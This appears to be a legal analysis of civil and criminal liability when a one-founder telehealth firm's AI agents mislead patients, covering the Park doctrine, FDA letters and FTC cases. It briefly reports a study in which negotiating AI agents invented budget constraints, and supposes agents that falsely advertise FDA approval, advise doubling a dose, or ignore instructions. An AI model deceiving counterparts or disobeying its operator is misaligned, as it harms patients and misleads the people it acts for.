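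1. Some wrongs require knowledge or intent. Examples are trading on inside information and agreeing to fix prices.
2. A company knows or intends only what the people who act for it know or intend.
3. An AI agent has no knowledge or intent in law.
4. No person at the company knew of the act or intended it.
5. Therefore neither the company nor anyone in it has committed the wrong.

Suppose a statute punished only those who knowingly made a false claim about a drug. In incident A, the advertisement that called the compounded drug FDA-approved ran for two weeks before the founder saw it. If a human copywriter had written it knowing the claim was false, her knowledge would have counted as the firm's from the first day. Because the advertising agent wrote it instead, the firm can argue in its defence that it did not know the claim was false during those two weeks. Diamantis fears that companies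 will respond by automating work before they have tested the software properly.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it covers only some wrongs. A victim can often sue for negligence over the same event without proving what anybody knew. Petrin thinks true gaps are "possible but likely rare". He identifies two: wrongs that require specific intent or knowledge, and unforeseeable harms that occur even though everyone took reasonable care. Rare gaps may still be important, since many of the most significant statutes on corporate misconduct require purpose or knowledge, as Diamantis notes.

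#### Did anybody really not know?

A prosecutor would probably start by disputing that no human knew. Gervais and Nay point to two doctrines that could help. Recklessness, which is enough for some offences, means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if she knew it.

To show what deployers should expect, one article describes 100 simulated sessions in which pairs of AI agents negotiated software licences. The agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. The article concludes that people who deploy such agents will find it harder to claim that they never expected deception.

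This supports a finding of negligence better than one of recklessness, which requires that the defendant was actually aware of the risk. An experiment in a law article is evidence only of what a founder could have learned. Wilful blindness does not obviously fit a founder who rarely reads her agents' messages because she is busy, but it would fit one who switched off the complaint alerts after the first patient fell ill.

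Courts have sometimes attributed knowledge to a large company by adding together what several employees knew. A firm with no employees has little human knowledge to combine. Brady's *Beyond Respondeat Superior* would count AI systems as part of the corporate collective, but that assumes an AI system can contribute knowledge, which is the point in dispute.

#### Changing the standard

Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a statute requires knowledge or purpose, they would have courts ask instead whether the people behind the program behaved reasonably. They argue that the law requires proof of a state of mind mainly to protect human freedom, because people who feared punishment for innocent mistakes would stop saying and doing valuable things. This reason does not apply to a program, which has no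 freedom to protect.

That is true of the program, but the article itself emphasizes that the people behind it would bear the liability. If a founder can be liable for a "knowing" wrong because she was careless, she too may avoid innocent and useful activities. Many people would accept this risk when the penalty is damages against a company, but it is much harder to accept when the penalty is prison.

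#### Treating the agent as an employee

In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) proposes extending vicarious liability to software. A company would "employ" an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's conduct as if the algorithm were a human employee. The example firm's support agent would easily qualify, because the founder controls it and would otherwise have to pay someone to do its job. A victim would then need to show only that the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a human employee had done the same.

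This still leaves the agent without a state of mind. Diamantis would treat a company that uses algorithms as having the same knowledge or intent as a company whose employees behaved in the same way. Slabe objects that investigators would have to establish a pattern of harmful behaviour, which may be difficult and expensive. He also objects that the firm's precautions would make no difference to its guilt, but that is already true when a human employee commits the wrong, so it is an objection to respondeat superior in general. Diamantis himself found in *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) that most available models of such liability fail the criteria he set.

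#### Looking for whoever could have prevented the harm

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt uses agency law as a way of thinking about AI and says expressly that he is not applying it directly. He would allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. In the example firm, the founder could have prevented the harm by changing the instructions, while the developer probably has the resources to remedy it. This is a sensible way to divide a loss between them, but it doesn't help a prosecutor who has to prove that somebody knew.

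#### Liability centred on the company

Petrin thinks AI may eventually change the law more radically, so that courts judge the company as a whole by objective standards and the personal fault of managers plays only a marginal role. Courts would then no longer need to find a human whose knowledge they could attribute to the company.

This would work well for an airline, which has assets to lose and managers who answer to a board. A one-founder firm has no board and may have few assets. If the founder's personal fault no longer mattered in law, the only person who could have prevented the harm might lose nothing except the company.

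### Incident B under each route

The table shows how each route applies to the patient's claim in incident B. He fell ill after the support agent told him to double his dose.

| Route | What it offers the patient | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent as a tool | The advice counts as the firm's own statement | He must still prove carelessness |
| Vicarious liability | No need to prove that the founder was careless | No human gave the advice |
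| Apparent authority | The firm answers for an agent it held out as its representative | No precedent treats software as an agent |
| Electronic-agent rules | A binding contract | He wants compensation for an injury, not a bargain enforced |
| The firm's own negligence | Compensation for the injury | He must show what a careful firm would have done |
| Product liability | A claim against the developer, which may have more money | He must prove a defect, and the founder's instructions may have caused the error |

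Negligence is the patient's easiest claim, and the tool theory supports it. He does not need a new doctrine, because the firm can act carelessly through the human founder who runs it. He also does not have to prove that anyone knew about the advice, but he does have to prove four things.

He must show that the firm owed him a duty of care. This should be straightforward, because the firm sold him the drug and invited him to ask its support agent about it.

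The firm must also have breached that duty, and the two sides would argue mostly about this. His lawyer would demand the agent's instructions, any test results and the records of its other conversations. If the founder never told the agent to pass questions about doses to a clinician, he has a strong case, because the risk was obvious and the instruction would have taken one sentence. If she did give that instruction, tested it on several hundred questions and checked samples of the replies every week, a jury might decide that she had been careful and that her firm was not at fault for the agent's error. Even then, he would win under Diamantis's employee model if the same advice from a human would have been negligent.

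He must also prove causation, which means showing that he doubled the dose because of the message and that the extra semaglutide made him ill. A screenshot of the message, like the one Moffatt had of the chatbot's answer, would be good evidence of what the agent told him. To show that the drug made him ill, he would need his hospital records and probably an expert witness.

Finally, he must prove his losses, such as the hospital bill and missed wages.

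In California, AB 316 would stop the firm from arguing that the agent alone was to blame. The firm could still argue that the patient should have kept to his prescribed dose or asked the clinician who prescribed it, and a jury that agreed could reduce his award. The firm could also try to shift part of the blame to the developer. Whether the agent's reply was also the unlicensed practice of medicine is a separate question.

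If he wins but the company has no insurance and little money, he may collect almost nothing unless he can also show that the founder is personally liable.

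## Criminal liability of responsible corporate officers

The founder can be criminally liable herself, however much her company can pay. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an officer of certain offences that he neither took part in nor knew about. The doctrine, also called the Park doctrine after a 1975 Supreme Court case, developed under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which also governs the compounded drugs that the example firm sells. Prosecutors do not have to show that anybody at the firm had a guilty mind, so a founder cannot defend herself by arguing that her AI agent is incapable of having one.

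### Misbranding by advertising

The Act makes it a crime to introduce a misbranded drug into interstate commerce, or to cause someone else to do so. The U.S. Code lists more than two dozen ways a drug or device can be misbranded, and two matter most to online sellers of compounded drugs. Section 502(a) covers a drug whose labeling is "false or misleading in any particular". Labeling means the label and other written material that accompanies the product. Section 502(bb), which Congress added in 2013, applies the same standard to the "advertising or promotion" of a compounded drug, so a prosecutor does not have to show that a social media advertisement counts as labeling.

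One misleading statement in an advertisement is enough to misbrand a drug, even if the drug itself is exactly what the patient ordered. It does not seem to matter who advertises. An older rule on prescription drug advertisements applies only to a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor, but Congress put no such limit in section 502(bb). A storefront that never handles the drug can therefore cause it to be misbranded. Congress exempted food sellers from the misdemeanour penalty when a food is misbranded only because of its advertising, but it did not do the same for drug sellers.

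### Dotterweich, Park and the DeCosters

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him with three counts involving two products, a cascara compound and digitalis tablets. *The Crime of Doing Nothing* (Gurney, Shapiro and Mays, 2007) reports that all three counts arose from one physician's order. Dotterweich's only connection with the shipment was that he had told his staff in general terms to fill physicians' orders. The jury convicted him but could not agree on a verdict for the company.

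An appeals court reversed Dotterweich's conviction because it thought only the company could be guilty, unless the company was a sham shielding him. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the offence covers everyone who has "a responsible share" in the unlawful transaction. He declined to define that group and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to apply the phrase sensibly. In his view, Congress had preferred to put the risk on people who could at least learn the rules before trading, rather than on a helpless public. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that Congress had not clearly said it was punishing officers. UNODC's *USA v. Dotterweich*, an entry in a United Nations case database, records a light sentence of a $500 fine on each count, with two of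 the fines suspended, and 60 days' probation.

John Park ran a much larger business, the grocery chain Acme Markets, which had about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to Park about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse, where they found droppings along the walls and a hole gnawed in a bale of lime Jell-O. After the FDA wrote to him again, Park asked the company's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore manager was taking care of the problem. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and found better conditions but still some contaminated food.

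Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction 6–3 in *United States v. Park* (1975). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that officers have a duty to seek out and remedy violations and, above all, to set up measures that prevent them. The 1970 letter counted against Park because largely the same people handled sanitation in both cities, so he had reason to distrust his system before it failed in Baltimore.

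Jack DeCoster and his son Peter went to prison, unlike Dotterweich and Park. Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. They stated that they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and investigators found nobody at the company who had known. But tests of the hens and barns had come back positive more and more often since 2006, and before July 2010 the company had tested its eggs only once. The trial judge fined each man $100,000 and sentenced him to three months in prison. Two of the three Eighth Circuit judges upheld the sentences in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

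### Elements, defences and penalties

Under *Park*, the prosecution must prove three things beyond reasonable doubt:

1. A violation of the Act occurred.
2. The defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent it or to correct it promptly.
3. He failed to do so.

A job title alone is not enough to convict an officer. He can also argue that he was "powerless", because the Act does not require what is "objectively impossible". He must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove that he did have the power. Courts do not readily accept the argument. *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* (Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1976 case in which the Ninth Circuit held that a defendant was not entitled to a jury instruction on it. The judges reasoned that someone far less vigilant than the law demands would have seen that the contamination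 was preventable.

A seller that received a drug in good faith can also avoid liability for the misdemeanour if it has a signed guaranty from its supplier that the drug is not adulterated or misbranded. Dotterweich had no guaranty. The founder of the example firm could ask her pharmacy for one, but it would cover the pharmacy's product, and the problem in incident A is her firm's advertisement. Frankfurter expressly left open whether a guaranty protects a seller that then makes its own claims.

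A first violation without fraudulent intent is a misdemeanour. The U.S. Code sets a maximum of one year in prison and a $1,000 fine, but a general sentencing statute raises the maximum fine for an individual to $100,000 if nobody dies. The offence becomes a felony if the defendant intended to defraud or mislead, or has a prior conviction under the Act. Johnson, in *United States v. Winslow, United States v. Maleknia, United States v. Daoust*, gives the maximum for the felony as three years and $250,000. These limits apply to each count.

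The federal health department can also exclude a convicted officer from programmes such as Medicare, which then no longer pay for what he supplies. It excluded three executives of Purdue, the company that sold the painkiller OxyContin, after they pleaded guilty to misdemeanours in 2007. A felony conviction can make exclusion mandatory, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Exclusion can end a career in hospitals or at a large drug company. It would matter much less to a founder whose customers all pay for weight-loss drugs themselves, unless she later wanted another job in health care.

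### Is the liability really strict?

Lawyers disagree about whether the doctrine punishes officers who did nothing wrong. Gurney and colleagues, who are defence lawyers, think it does. They call it "strict, vicarious liability" and argue that for every mislabeled product there is an owner or chief executive who had the authority, at least on paper, to prevent the mistake. Burger's refusal to make the prosecution prove "wrongful action" gives them some support, and so does the Act's history. In 1948 the Senate passed an amendment to punish only wilful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators from the two houses removed it.

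Other passages in *Park* suggest a negligence standard. Burger wrote that a responsible share in a violation implies "some measure of blameworthiness", and he quoted an earlier opinion's statement that the accused can usually prevent the violation with reasonable care. Justice Potter Stewart dissented because he thought the trial judge had told the jurors to convict Park if they found him responsible, without explaining what that meant. But he agreed with the standard in Burger's opinion, which he called "the language of negligence". The FDA's parent department took a similar view in 1976, when it told a Senate committee that the law punished an officer's "personal neglect".

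The three judges in *DeCoster* each wrote an opinion. Judge Diana Murphy held that an officer is liable for his own failure to prevent a violation, not for his subordinates' acts, and that the DeCosters had been negligent. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed, and added that *Park* requires negligence for a conviction. Judge Arlen Beam would not have allowed a prison sentence without a guilty mind. Fleder and Thomas (2016), in *The Biggest Park Doctrine Ruling in Over 40 Years?*, point out that all three seemed to agree that it would be unconstitutional to imprison an officer merely because of his relationship to a subordinate who broke the law.

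The negligence reading now has the better support, but it helps officers less than it may seem to. An officer's ignorance is no defence on either reading, and Burger demanded "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance", which is more than ordinary care. An officer whose good system fails once should go free on the negligence reading, but on the strict reading she is guilty unless she could not have prevented the failure.

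### The FDA's letters to telehealth firms

The FDA has mostly enforced misbranding law against telehealth advertisers by sending them letters. In September 2025 it announced "aggressive enforcement" against misleading consumer drug advertising. Ropes & Gray, in its review of the year, counted more than 125 letters in that campaign, sent to drug makers and pharmacies as well as telehealth companies. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA takes aim at misleading online claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2026) describes more than 40 letters in late 2025 about claims that compounded weight-loss drugs were equivalent to approved ones. The FDA sent the batch that included MEDVi's letter in February 2026 and 25 more letters in June.

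In the June letters, the FDA repeated its two objections from the MEDVi letter, about branded labels and implied approval. It also objected that some companies had called their pharmacy "FDA-approved" or "FDA-licensed", although the FDA does not approve or license pharmacies.

The FDA does not always address its letters to a named person. It addressed *Join Josie MARCS-CMS 717986* (2026) to "Join Josie", with a shared company mailbox as the only address, and named no person in the letter. It addressed its June letter, *OrderlyMeds LLC dba OrderlyMeds MARCS-CMS 728291* (2026), to the company's chief medical officer by name, at a street address in Georgia. In both letters, the FDA cites sections 502(a) and 502(bb), asks for a reply within 15 working days and threatens seizure or an injunction.

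The FDA does not have to warn anyone before a prosecution. Dotterweich complained that he had not been given the opportunity the Act provides to present his views, but the Supreme Court held that the prosecution could proceed without it. A warning is still useful evidence. The 1970 letter undermined Park's claim that he could trust his subordinates, and if an officer keeps an advertisement running after a warning, it is easier to prove that he intends to mislead. According to the FDA's manual, as quoted by Gurney and colleagues, the agency ordinarily seeks criminal charges only after a warning or some other notice.

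A letter sent to a shared mailbox may never be read by a human. The FDA sent both letters by email and asked for a read receipt, but if an AI agent handles the mailbox, the receipt shows only that software opened the message. The founder could still be guilty of the misdemeanour, because she chose to let software read her mail. But on a felony charge, a letter she never saw would be poor evidence of her intent. The FDA can avoid this problem by writing to a named person who controls the advertising, which a chief medical officer may not. In a one-founder firm that person is the founder, but the FDA may not know who she is, because states such as Delaware do not make companies publish their owners' names.

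### Whom prosecutors choose

Bentivoglio and colleagues, who also defend companies, reviewed about ten years of prosecutions and found that the government had mainly charged officers who allegedly knew of the violation or the conditions that led to it. The table shows several of their examples. Nearly all of these officers pleaded guilty, so courts never tested most of the allegations.

| Officers | Violation | Alleged knowledge |
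|---|---|---|
| Four executives of Synthes | Unauthorised trials of bone cement in spinal surgery | They knew of the trials and the danger to patients |
| Mark Hermelin of KV Pharmaceutical, 2011 | Oversized morphine tablets | He did not know when the tablets shipped, but later told staff to write little down |
| Two principals of Jensen Farms, 2013 | Contaminated melons, linked to 33 deaths | They knew the company had not adopted an essential safety procedure |
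| Three executives of Purdue, 2007 | Misleading claims about OxyContin | None |
| Gary Osborn, pharmacy owner, 2012 | Painkiller of the wrong strength, linked to three deaths | None |

The prosecution of Shaun Thaxter, the former chief executive of Indivior, is the closest precedent for holding an officer criminally liable for a misleading statement he did not make. Indivior sold Suboxone Film, a treatment for opioid addiction. In 2011 and 2012 one of its managers gave the Massachusetts Medicaid programme data that falsely suggested the film had the lowest rate of accidental exposure among children. Prosecutors charged Thaxter with failing to prevent and correct the misleading data, but did not allege that he had any part in sending it. He pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour, and in October 2020 a judge sentenced him to six months in prison and ordered him to pay a $100,000 fine and forfeit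 $500,000. The plea helped resolve a much larger investigation, and Ropes & Gray cautions that the unpublished evidence may have shown more direct involvement.

Johnson, a former FDA lawyer, presents the more recent case against executives of Magellan Diagnostics as another use of the Park doctrine. The company had concealed a fault that made its lead-testing devices give falsely low results for thousands of children and other patients. The chief executive, Amy Winslow, and the chief operating officer, Hossein Maleknia, pleaded guilty to felonies that require intent to defraud or mislead. The head of quality assurance pleaded guilty to making false statements. These pleas rest on what the three executives knew and did, so the case is weak evidence that prosecutors still charge officers who knew nothing. HHS OIG's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements*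 (2025) records a year of home detention for Winslow, nine months for Maleknia and a year's probation for their colleague. None went to prison, although they had admitted worse conduct than Thaxter.

Other recent defendants also allegedly acted with intent. In December 2025 the owner of a sleep clinic in Washington State pleaded guilty to altering recalled breathing machines and supplying them to patients, with intent to defraud or mislead. Convictions of any kind are few. TRAC, which compiles federal court data, lists six under the Act's penalty section for fiscal year 2026, though the count may not cover the whole year.

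### Executive Order 14294

President Trump signed Executive Order 14294, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, on 9 May 2025. It describes strict-liability criminal regulatory offences as "disfavored". New regulations with criminal penalties should specify the state of mind required for each element, and the order requires extra review of any new strict-liability offence. Agencies must also list the regulations they can enforce through criminal law. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the government will give priority to prosecuting people who knowingly violate regulations and cause significant harm.

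The order did not abolish the misdemeanour, which only Congress can do. It may not apply to incident A, because it concerns regulations, whereas a false advertisement for a compounded drug violates the statute itself. Ropes & Gray still thinks the order could greatly reduce prosecutions under the Act if the government implements it as written. Latham & Watkins (2025), another law firm, thinks the order's practical effects may be limited.

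The FDA and the Justice Department have since acted largely in line with the order, but that does not prove the order caused it. The FDA has sent letters threatening civil action, and the individual convictions in Ropes & Gray's review of 2025 involved fraud, false statements or intent to mislead. But prosecutors already preferred such cases, and the Magellan executives pleaded guilty two months before Trump signed the order. The Justice Department's reorganisation may matter as much as the order. In 2025 the department dissolved its Consumer Protection Branch, which had coordinated prosecutions under the Act, and divided most of the branch's work between two other units. The department and the FDA also lost many experienced staff.

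The order does not give a founder immunity. Prosecutors ordinarily have five years to bring a federal charge, so a later administration could prosecute an offence that this one ignored.

### Incident A

The advertisement in incident A falsely described compounded semaglutide as FDA-approved, so the drug was misbranded under section 502(bb) while the advertisement ran. If the advertisement appeared on the firm's website, the FDA would probably cite section 502(a) too, as it did in its letters. The offence also requires a shipment in interstate commerce, and a firm that receives 24,000 prescription requests a month will have made many such shipments in two weeks.

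It does not matter here that no human wrote the advertisement. Rats contaminated Acme's food in *Park* and bacteria contaminated the DeCosters' eggs, and no court had to decide whether the source of the contamination was the company's legal agent. The prosecution has to prove that the advertising was false and that the founder had the authority to stop it. She wrote the AI agent's instructions and could have switched it off at any time.

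She also failed to prevent or promptly correct the violation. She told the agent to bring in as many patients as the budget allowed and did not mention FDA approval, although the FDA had publicly warned dozens of similar firms about that kind of claim. A filter that blocked advertisements containing the words "FDA-approved" would have caught this one. She did not look at the advertisement for two weeks. A jury could easily find her negligent, so she would probably be guilty of the misdemeanour on either reading of *Park*.

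The felony would be much harder to prove. Her instruction may have encouraged exaggeration, but it does not show that she intended to mislead anyone. The evidence of intent would be stronger if she saw the advertisement and left it running because it increased sales. If she withdrew it at once, the most likely official response would be a warning letter.

### Is a sole founder the easiest officer to convict?

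A sole founder can hardly dispute that she had the authority to prevent a violation. Park could say that he had relied on a vice-president in Baltimore, but she has no human subordinate. She might have been guilty even under the narrower rule that the Supreme Court rejected in *Dotterweich*, under which an individual was liable only if the company was his alter ego.

Osborn's case supports this view. He owned a small compounding pharmacy and was its president, sole director and pharmacist-in-charge. Prosecutors claimed only that he was responsible for procedures, equipment and training, not that he knew about the faulty painkiller. They still asked for a prison sentence, citing the pharmacy's history of bad inspections, but he received only a small financial penalty. Bentivoglio and colleagues suggest that his case may differ from the others because he had dominant control over a small organisation.

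Treating the AI agent as merely a tool could make her position worse, because a prosecutor could then argue that she placed the advertisement herself. In *United States v. Carlson*, another 2016 case, the Eighth Circuit applied strict liability to a defendant who had personally taken part in misdemeanour violations. The dispute about negligence concerns officers who answer for what their subordinates do, so she might not be able to rely on it. She could reply that she did not personally take part in publishing an advertisement she had neither written nor seen.

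A sole founder may be the easiest officer to convict but not the most likely to be charged, because the officers prosecutors have charged were usually ones with evidence against them of knowing about the violation. In a firm without employees, nobody can testify that they warned the founder, so investigators would have to rely on her instructions, the agents' logs and records of what she opened.

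Her authority also has limits. If the contracted pharmacy shipped contaminated vials, she could have stopped selling them, but she could not have cleaned its equipment. A prosecutor would have to show that she could have discovered the problem or chosen a better pharmacy. Incident A is simpler because the whole violation took place inside a system she controlled.

### Objections

The founder cannot read every message the agents send to patients, but she can approve each new advertisement before it appears, and publish fewer if there are too many to check. Burger reasoned similarly in Park that even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops, a president could still prevent elementary hygiene failures in 16 warehouses. Holding the founder liable is harder to justify if she checks carefully but misses one advertisement. In 1976 the FDA's parent department assured senators that the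 agency did not recommend prosecution in such cases, because no system is foolproof. Such a policy protects officers less than a clear legal requirement of negligence would.

Suppose a founder forbids her AI agent to claim FDA approval in advertisements, and the agent does so anyway. In *United States v. Starr* (1976), a food company's secretary-treasurer had ordered a janitor to deal with mice in a warehouse, and the janitor deliberately did not. The Ninth Circuit upheld the officer's conviction because he should have foreseen such failures and guarded against them. A founder should likewise expect an AI agent to ignore an instruction occasionally. She would have a better defence if an intruder broke into a well-secured advertising account and posted the false claim, and she removed it as soon as she could.

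The objection that prosecutions are too rare to deter anyone is largely right. The FDA has sent far more letters than prosecutors have won convictions, and a founder who expects nothing worse than a letter may put off complying until one arrives. The doctrine still gives prosecutors leverage in settlement talks, since they can threaten an officer with prison without having to prove what he knew. But the outcome can be mild even for a sole owner. In February 2025 prosecutors charged the sole owner of a medical-supply company with felony misbranding and agreed to defer the case if, among other conditions, he completed 100 hours of community service. His company paid $1 million.

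**The doctrine covers too few kinds of harm.** It applies mainly under public-welfare laws, which regulate products and activities that can injure many people who cannot protect themselves. Courts have applied it under food and drug laws and some environmental laws. A founder whose agents sell misleading investment advice would ordinarily be charged with fraud, which requires intent. The limit is deliberate, because convicting people who did not know of an offence is easier to justify when they chose to sell something dangerous. But it leaves gaps even within telehealth. In incident B, a prosecutor would have to argue that a private message telling one patient to double his dose counts as labeling or promotion. Incident C involves no false claim to a customer about the drug, so misbranding by advertising does not cover it, even though the omission put a patient at risk of cancer.

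## The founder's civil liability for AI marketing and support

Prosecutions under the Park doctrine are rare, and a founder whose agents mislead customers is more likely to face a civil suit. Her company is usually the first defendant. Under Delaware's limited liability company statute, an owner is not liable for the company's debts "solely" because she is an owner. A regulator or customer who seeks the founder's own money therefore has to connect her personally with the wrong.

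### The FTC's test for individuals

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, even if the advertiser did not intend to. Customers cannot sue under the Act themselves, so they have to rely on state law.

If the company broke the Act, courts generally apply a two-step test to the individuals behind it:

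1. A court can issue an injunction against anyone who took part directly in the deception or had authority to control it.
2. A court can order that person to pay only if he or she also had a certain degree of knowledge. It is enough that the person knew of the misrepresentation, was recklessly indifferent to whether it was true, or was aware of a high probability of fraud and deliberately avoided learning the truth.

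The FTC does not have to prove that the founder intended to defraud anyone. Since *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), courts have also treated heavy involvement in a business as evidence of knowledge.

A sole owner plainly has authority to control the company, so the dispute will be about what she knew. In January 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held Ronald Clarke, the chief executive of the fuel-card company Corpay, liable on four of five counts. JD Supra's *FTC Wins Eleventh Circuit Ruling Over Hidden Fees and Deceptive Marketing* lists internal messages, data on customer complaints and reports about fees among the evidence against him. The fifth count concerned advertisements that falsely promised customers they could limit some cards to fuel. Courthouse News reports that Clarke escaped liability on that count because none of the communications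 the FTC cited dealt specifically with those advertisements. The appeal concerned an injunction, so the Eleventh Circuit seems to require some knowledge even when the FTC is not collecting money.

Knowledge was also the unresolved issue in the FTC's case against Doxo, an online bill-payment company. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the judge refused to decide before trial whether Doxo's officers were liable under a subscription law, because the parties disputed what each officer knew. Doxo had accused the FTC of trying to bankrupt its executives (Riley, 2026, *FTC, Doxo Trade Blows In Online Consumer Deception Case*). The case settled in August 2026 for $2.1 million, and the settlement covered claims against two co-founders (Law360, *Doxo To Pay FTC $2.1M Over Misleading Ads And Fees*).

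### Which money remedies survive

In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court made it much harder for the FTC to obtain refunds. A lower court had ordered a payday lender, Scott Tucker, and his companies to pay $1.27 billion under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The justices held unanimously that section 13(b), which authorises injunctions, does not authorise orders to repay money.

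The FTC still has several ways to obtain money:

- **Breach of a specific rule or statute.** Section 19 of the Act allows refunds and damages when a company breaks an FTC rule or certain statutes. One of these is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which requires online sellers of subscriptions to disclose the terms, obtain consent and offer a simple way to cancel. A court can add civil penalties if the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful or the circumstances made it obvious.
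- **The slow route for ordinary deception.** The FTC first obtains an administrative order against the practice. It then has to persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent.
- **Breach of an existing order.** In 2025 the maximum penalty was $53,088 for each violation.

State authorities can also seek money under their own laws, and defendants often agree to pay in a settlement.

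An order against an individual still binds her at her next company. Shawn Talbott agreed to one about health claims in 2005. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) records that in June 2026 the agency asked a court to consider holding him and Amare Global, a supplement seller, in contempt. In another case it lists, a court found a payment processor and two individuals in contempt of a 2015 order and required $6.5 million in compensation. Gallagher set up MEDVi in two months. A founder who can start again that quickly may have more to fear from a lasting order than from losing one company.

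### Fake reviews and invented doctors

An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 prohibits businesses from creating reviews or customer testimonials by people who do not exist or never used the product, whether a person or an AI agent writes them. A business that only spreads somebody else's fake testimonial breaks the rule if it knew or should have known that the testimonial was fake. In May 2026 the government brought a case under the rule against an Illinois business, B.E.S.T. GDR, and an individual, Yosef Bernath.

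The rule covers customers and celebrities, and an invented doctor who recommends a drug is ordinarily neither. The FTC's Endorsement Guides do cover experts, but they only explain how the agency applies section 5. Because they are not a rule, breaching them does not give the agency the quick route to refunds. A founder whose agent invents a satisfied patient therefore faces penalties sooner than one whose agent invents a physician, although the physician may persuade more people to take the drug.

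Regulators are less likely to pursue the company that supplied the software. Hinch Newman's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC "Means and Instrumentalities" Liability* reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce reviews. The law firm thinks this may significantly limit the agency's power to hold a company liable for giving others the means to deceive.

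### The telehealth cases

The government's suit over Cerebral, an online mental health company, goes furthest in pursuing a founder personally. According to the Justice Department's *United States Sues Telehealth Providers and Executives for Unfair and Deceptive Conduct*, the complaint of May 2024 names Kyle Robertson, Cerebral's founder and former chief executive. It alleges that Cerebral sent patients' health information to advertisers through tracking software, at Robertson's direction, and made subscriptions hard to cancel. It also alleges that Robertson and another executive, Alex Martelli, had employees pose as patients and post fake reviews. Cerebral agreed to pay about $5 million in refunds and a $10 million penalty, but the government suspended $8 million of the penalty because the company could not afford it. Robertson did not join the settlement, which Cerebral announced in April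 2024. Fierce Healthcare quotes the FTC's claim that he had "extensive personal involvement" in the practices.

The same complaint covers Zealthy, a telehealth company that Robertson founded in May 2022, the month he left Cerebral. In 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to freeze Zealthy's assets and appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a company's property. Fierce Healthcare's *DOJ seeks immediate asset freeze, receivership against telehealth company Zealthy* reports new allegations, including that call-centre workers with no medical licence ordered prescriptions in doctors' names. According to Van Alstin's *DOJ seeks to freeze assets of telehealth company*, the department also claims that Zealthy told its service staff not to cancel angry customers' accounts. If the staff had been AI agents, the written instruction would be the main evidence.

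NextMed sold memberships that gave customers access to prescribers of GLP-1 drugs. In July 2025 the FTC accused the company, its founder Robert Epstein and its chief executive Frank Leonardo of using before-and-after photographs of people who were not its customers. It also alleged that they published fake testimonials, gave customers refunds or gift cards for removing bad reviews, and claimed without adequate evidence that members lost 53 pounds on average. Many customers waited a long time to cancel because NextMed had too few support staff. The final order requires the company and both men to pay $150,000, bans fake reviews and requires evidence for claims about typical weight loss.

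The photographs in the NextMed case resemble the ones Futurism found on MEDVi's early site, so the NextMed order is some guide to what Gallagher might face. MEDVi's net profit in 2025 was about $178,000 a day, more than the entire payment in the NextMed case. Repeat violations would cost far more, since the FTC could seek a penalty for each breach of the order.

Hims & Hers is the largest company of the three. The FTC sued it on 29 July 2026 with Utah and the Los Angeles County Counsel, who acted for California. The suit alleges that Hims promised a free consultation but charged most customers for a prescription soon after they submitted a questionnaire, without giving them a chance to discuss or decline the treatment. It also alleges that customers had to choose "add/remove items from order" and click through several screens to find the cancel button, and that Hims gave health information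 to Meta and Snap. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) names the company as the only defendant and seeks money under section 19 and ROSCA.

Hughes (2026) reports in *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices* that Hims called the claims "baseless". According to HealthDay (2026), Hims also said that its privacy policy lets patients choose how it uses their data and that the FTC wanted headlines.

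The FTC has not explained why it named individuals at NextMed but not at Hims, though company size may be part of the reason. ZwillGen's *FTC Take Note* (2024), a law firm's critique of suits against executives, argues that the agency long held individuals liable only when the company was hard to distinguish from one person. But in September 2025 a court held that two Amazon executives could be personally liable over the company's subscription practices, and Orrick's *Amazon Ruling Marks New Era of Personal Liability for Execs* (2025) treats the decision as a warning to senior officers at major corporations. Whether or not size matters, a one-founder telehealth firm is a likely target.

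### Affiliates

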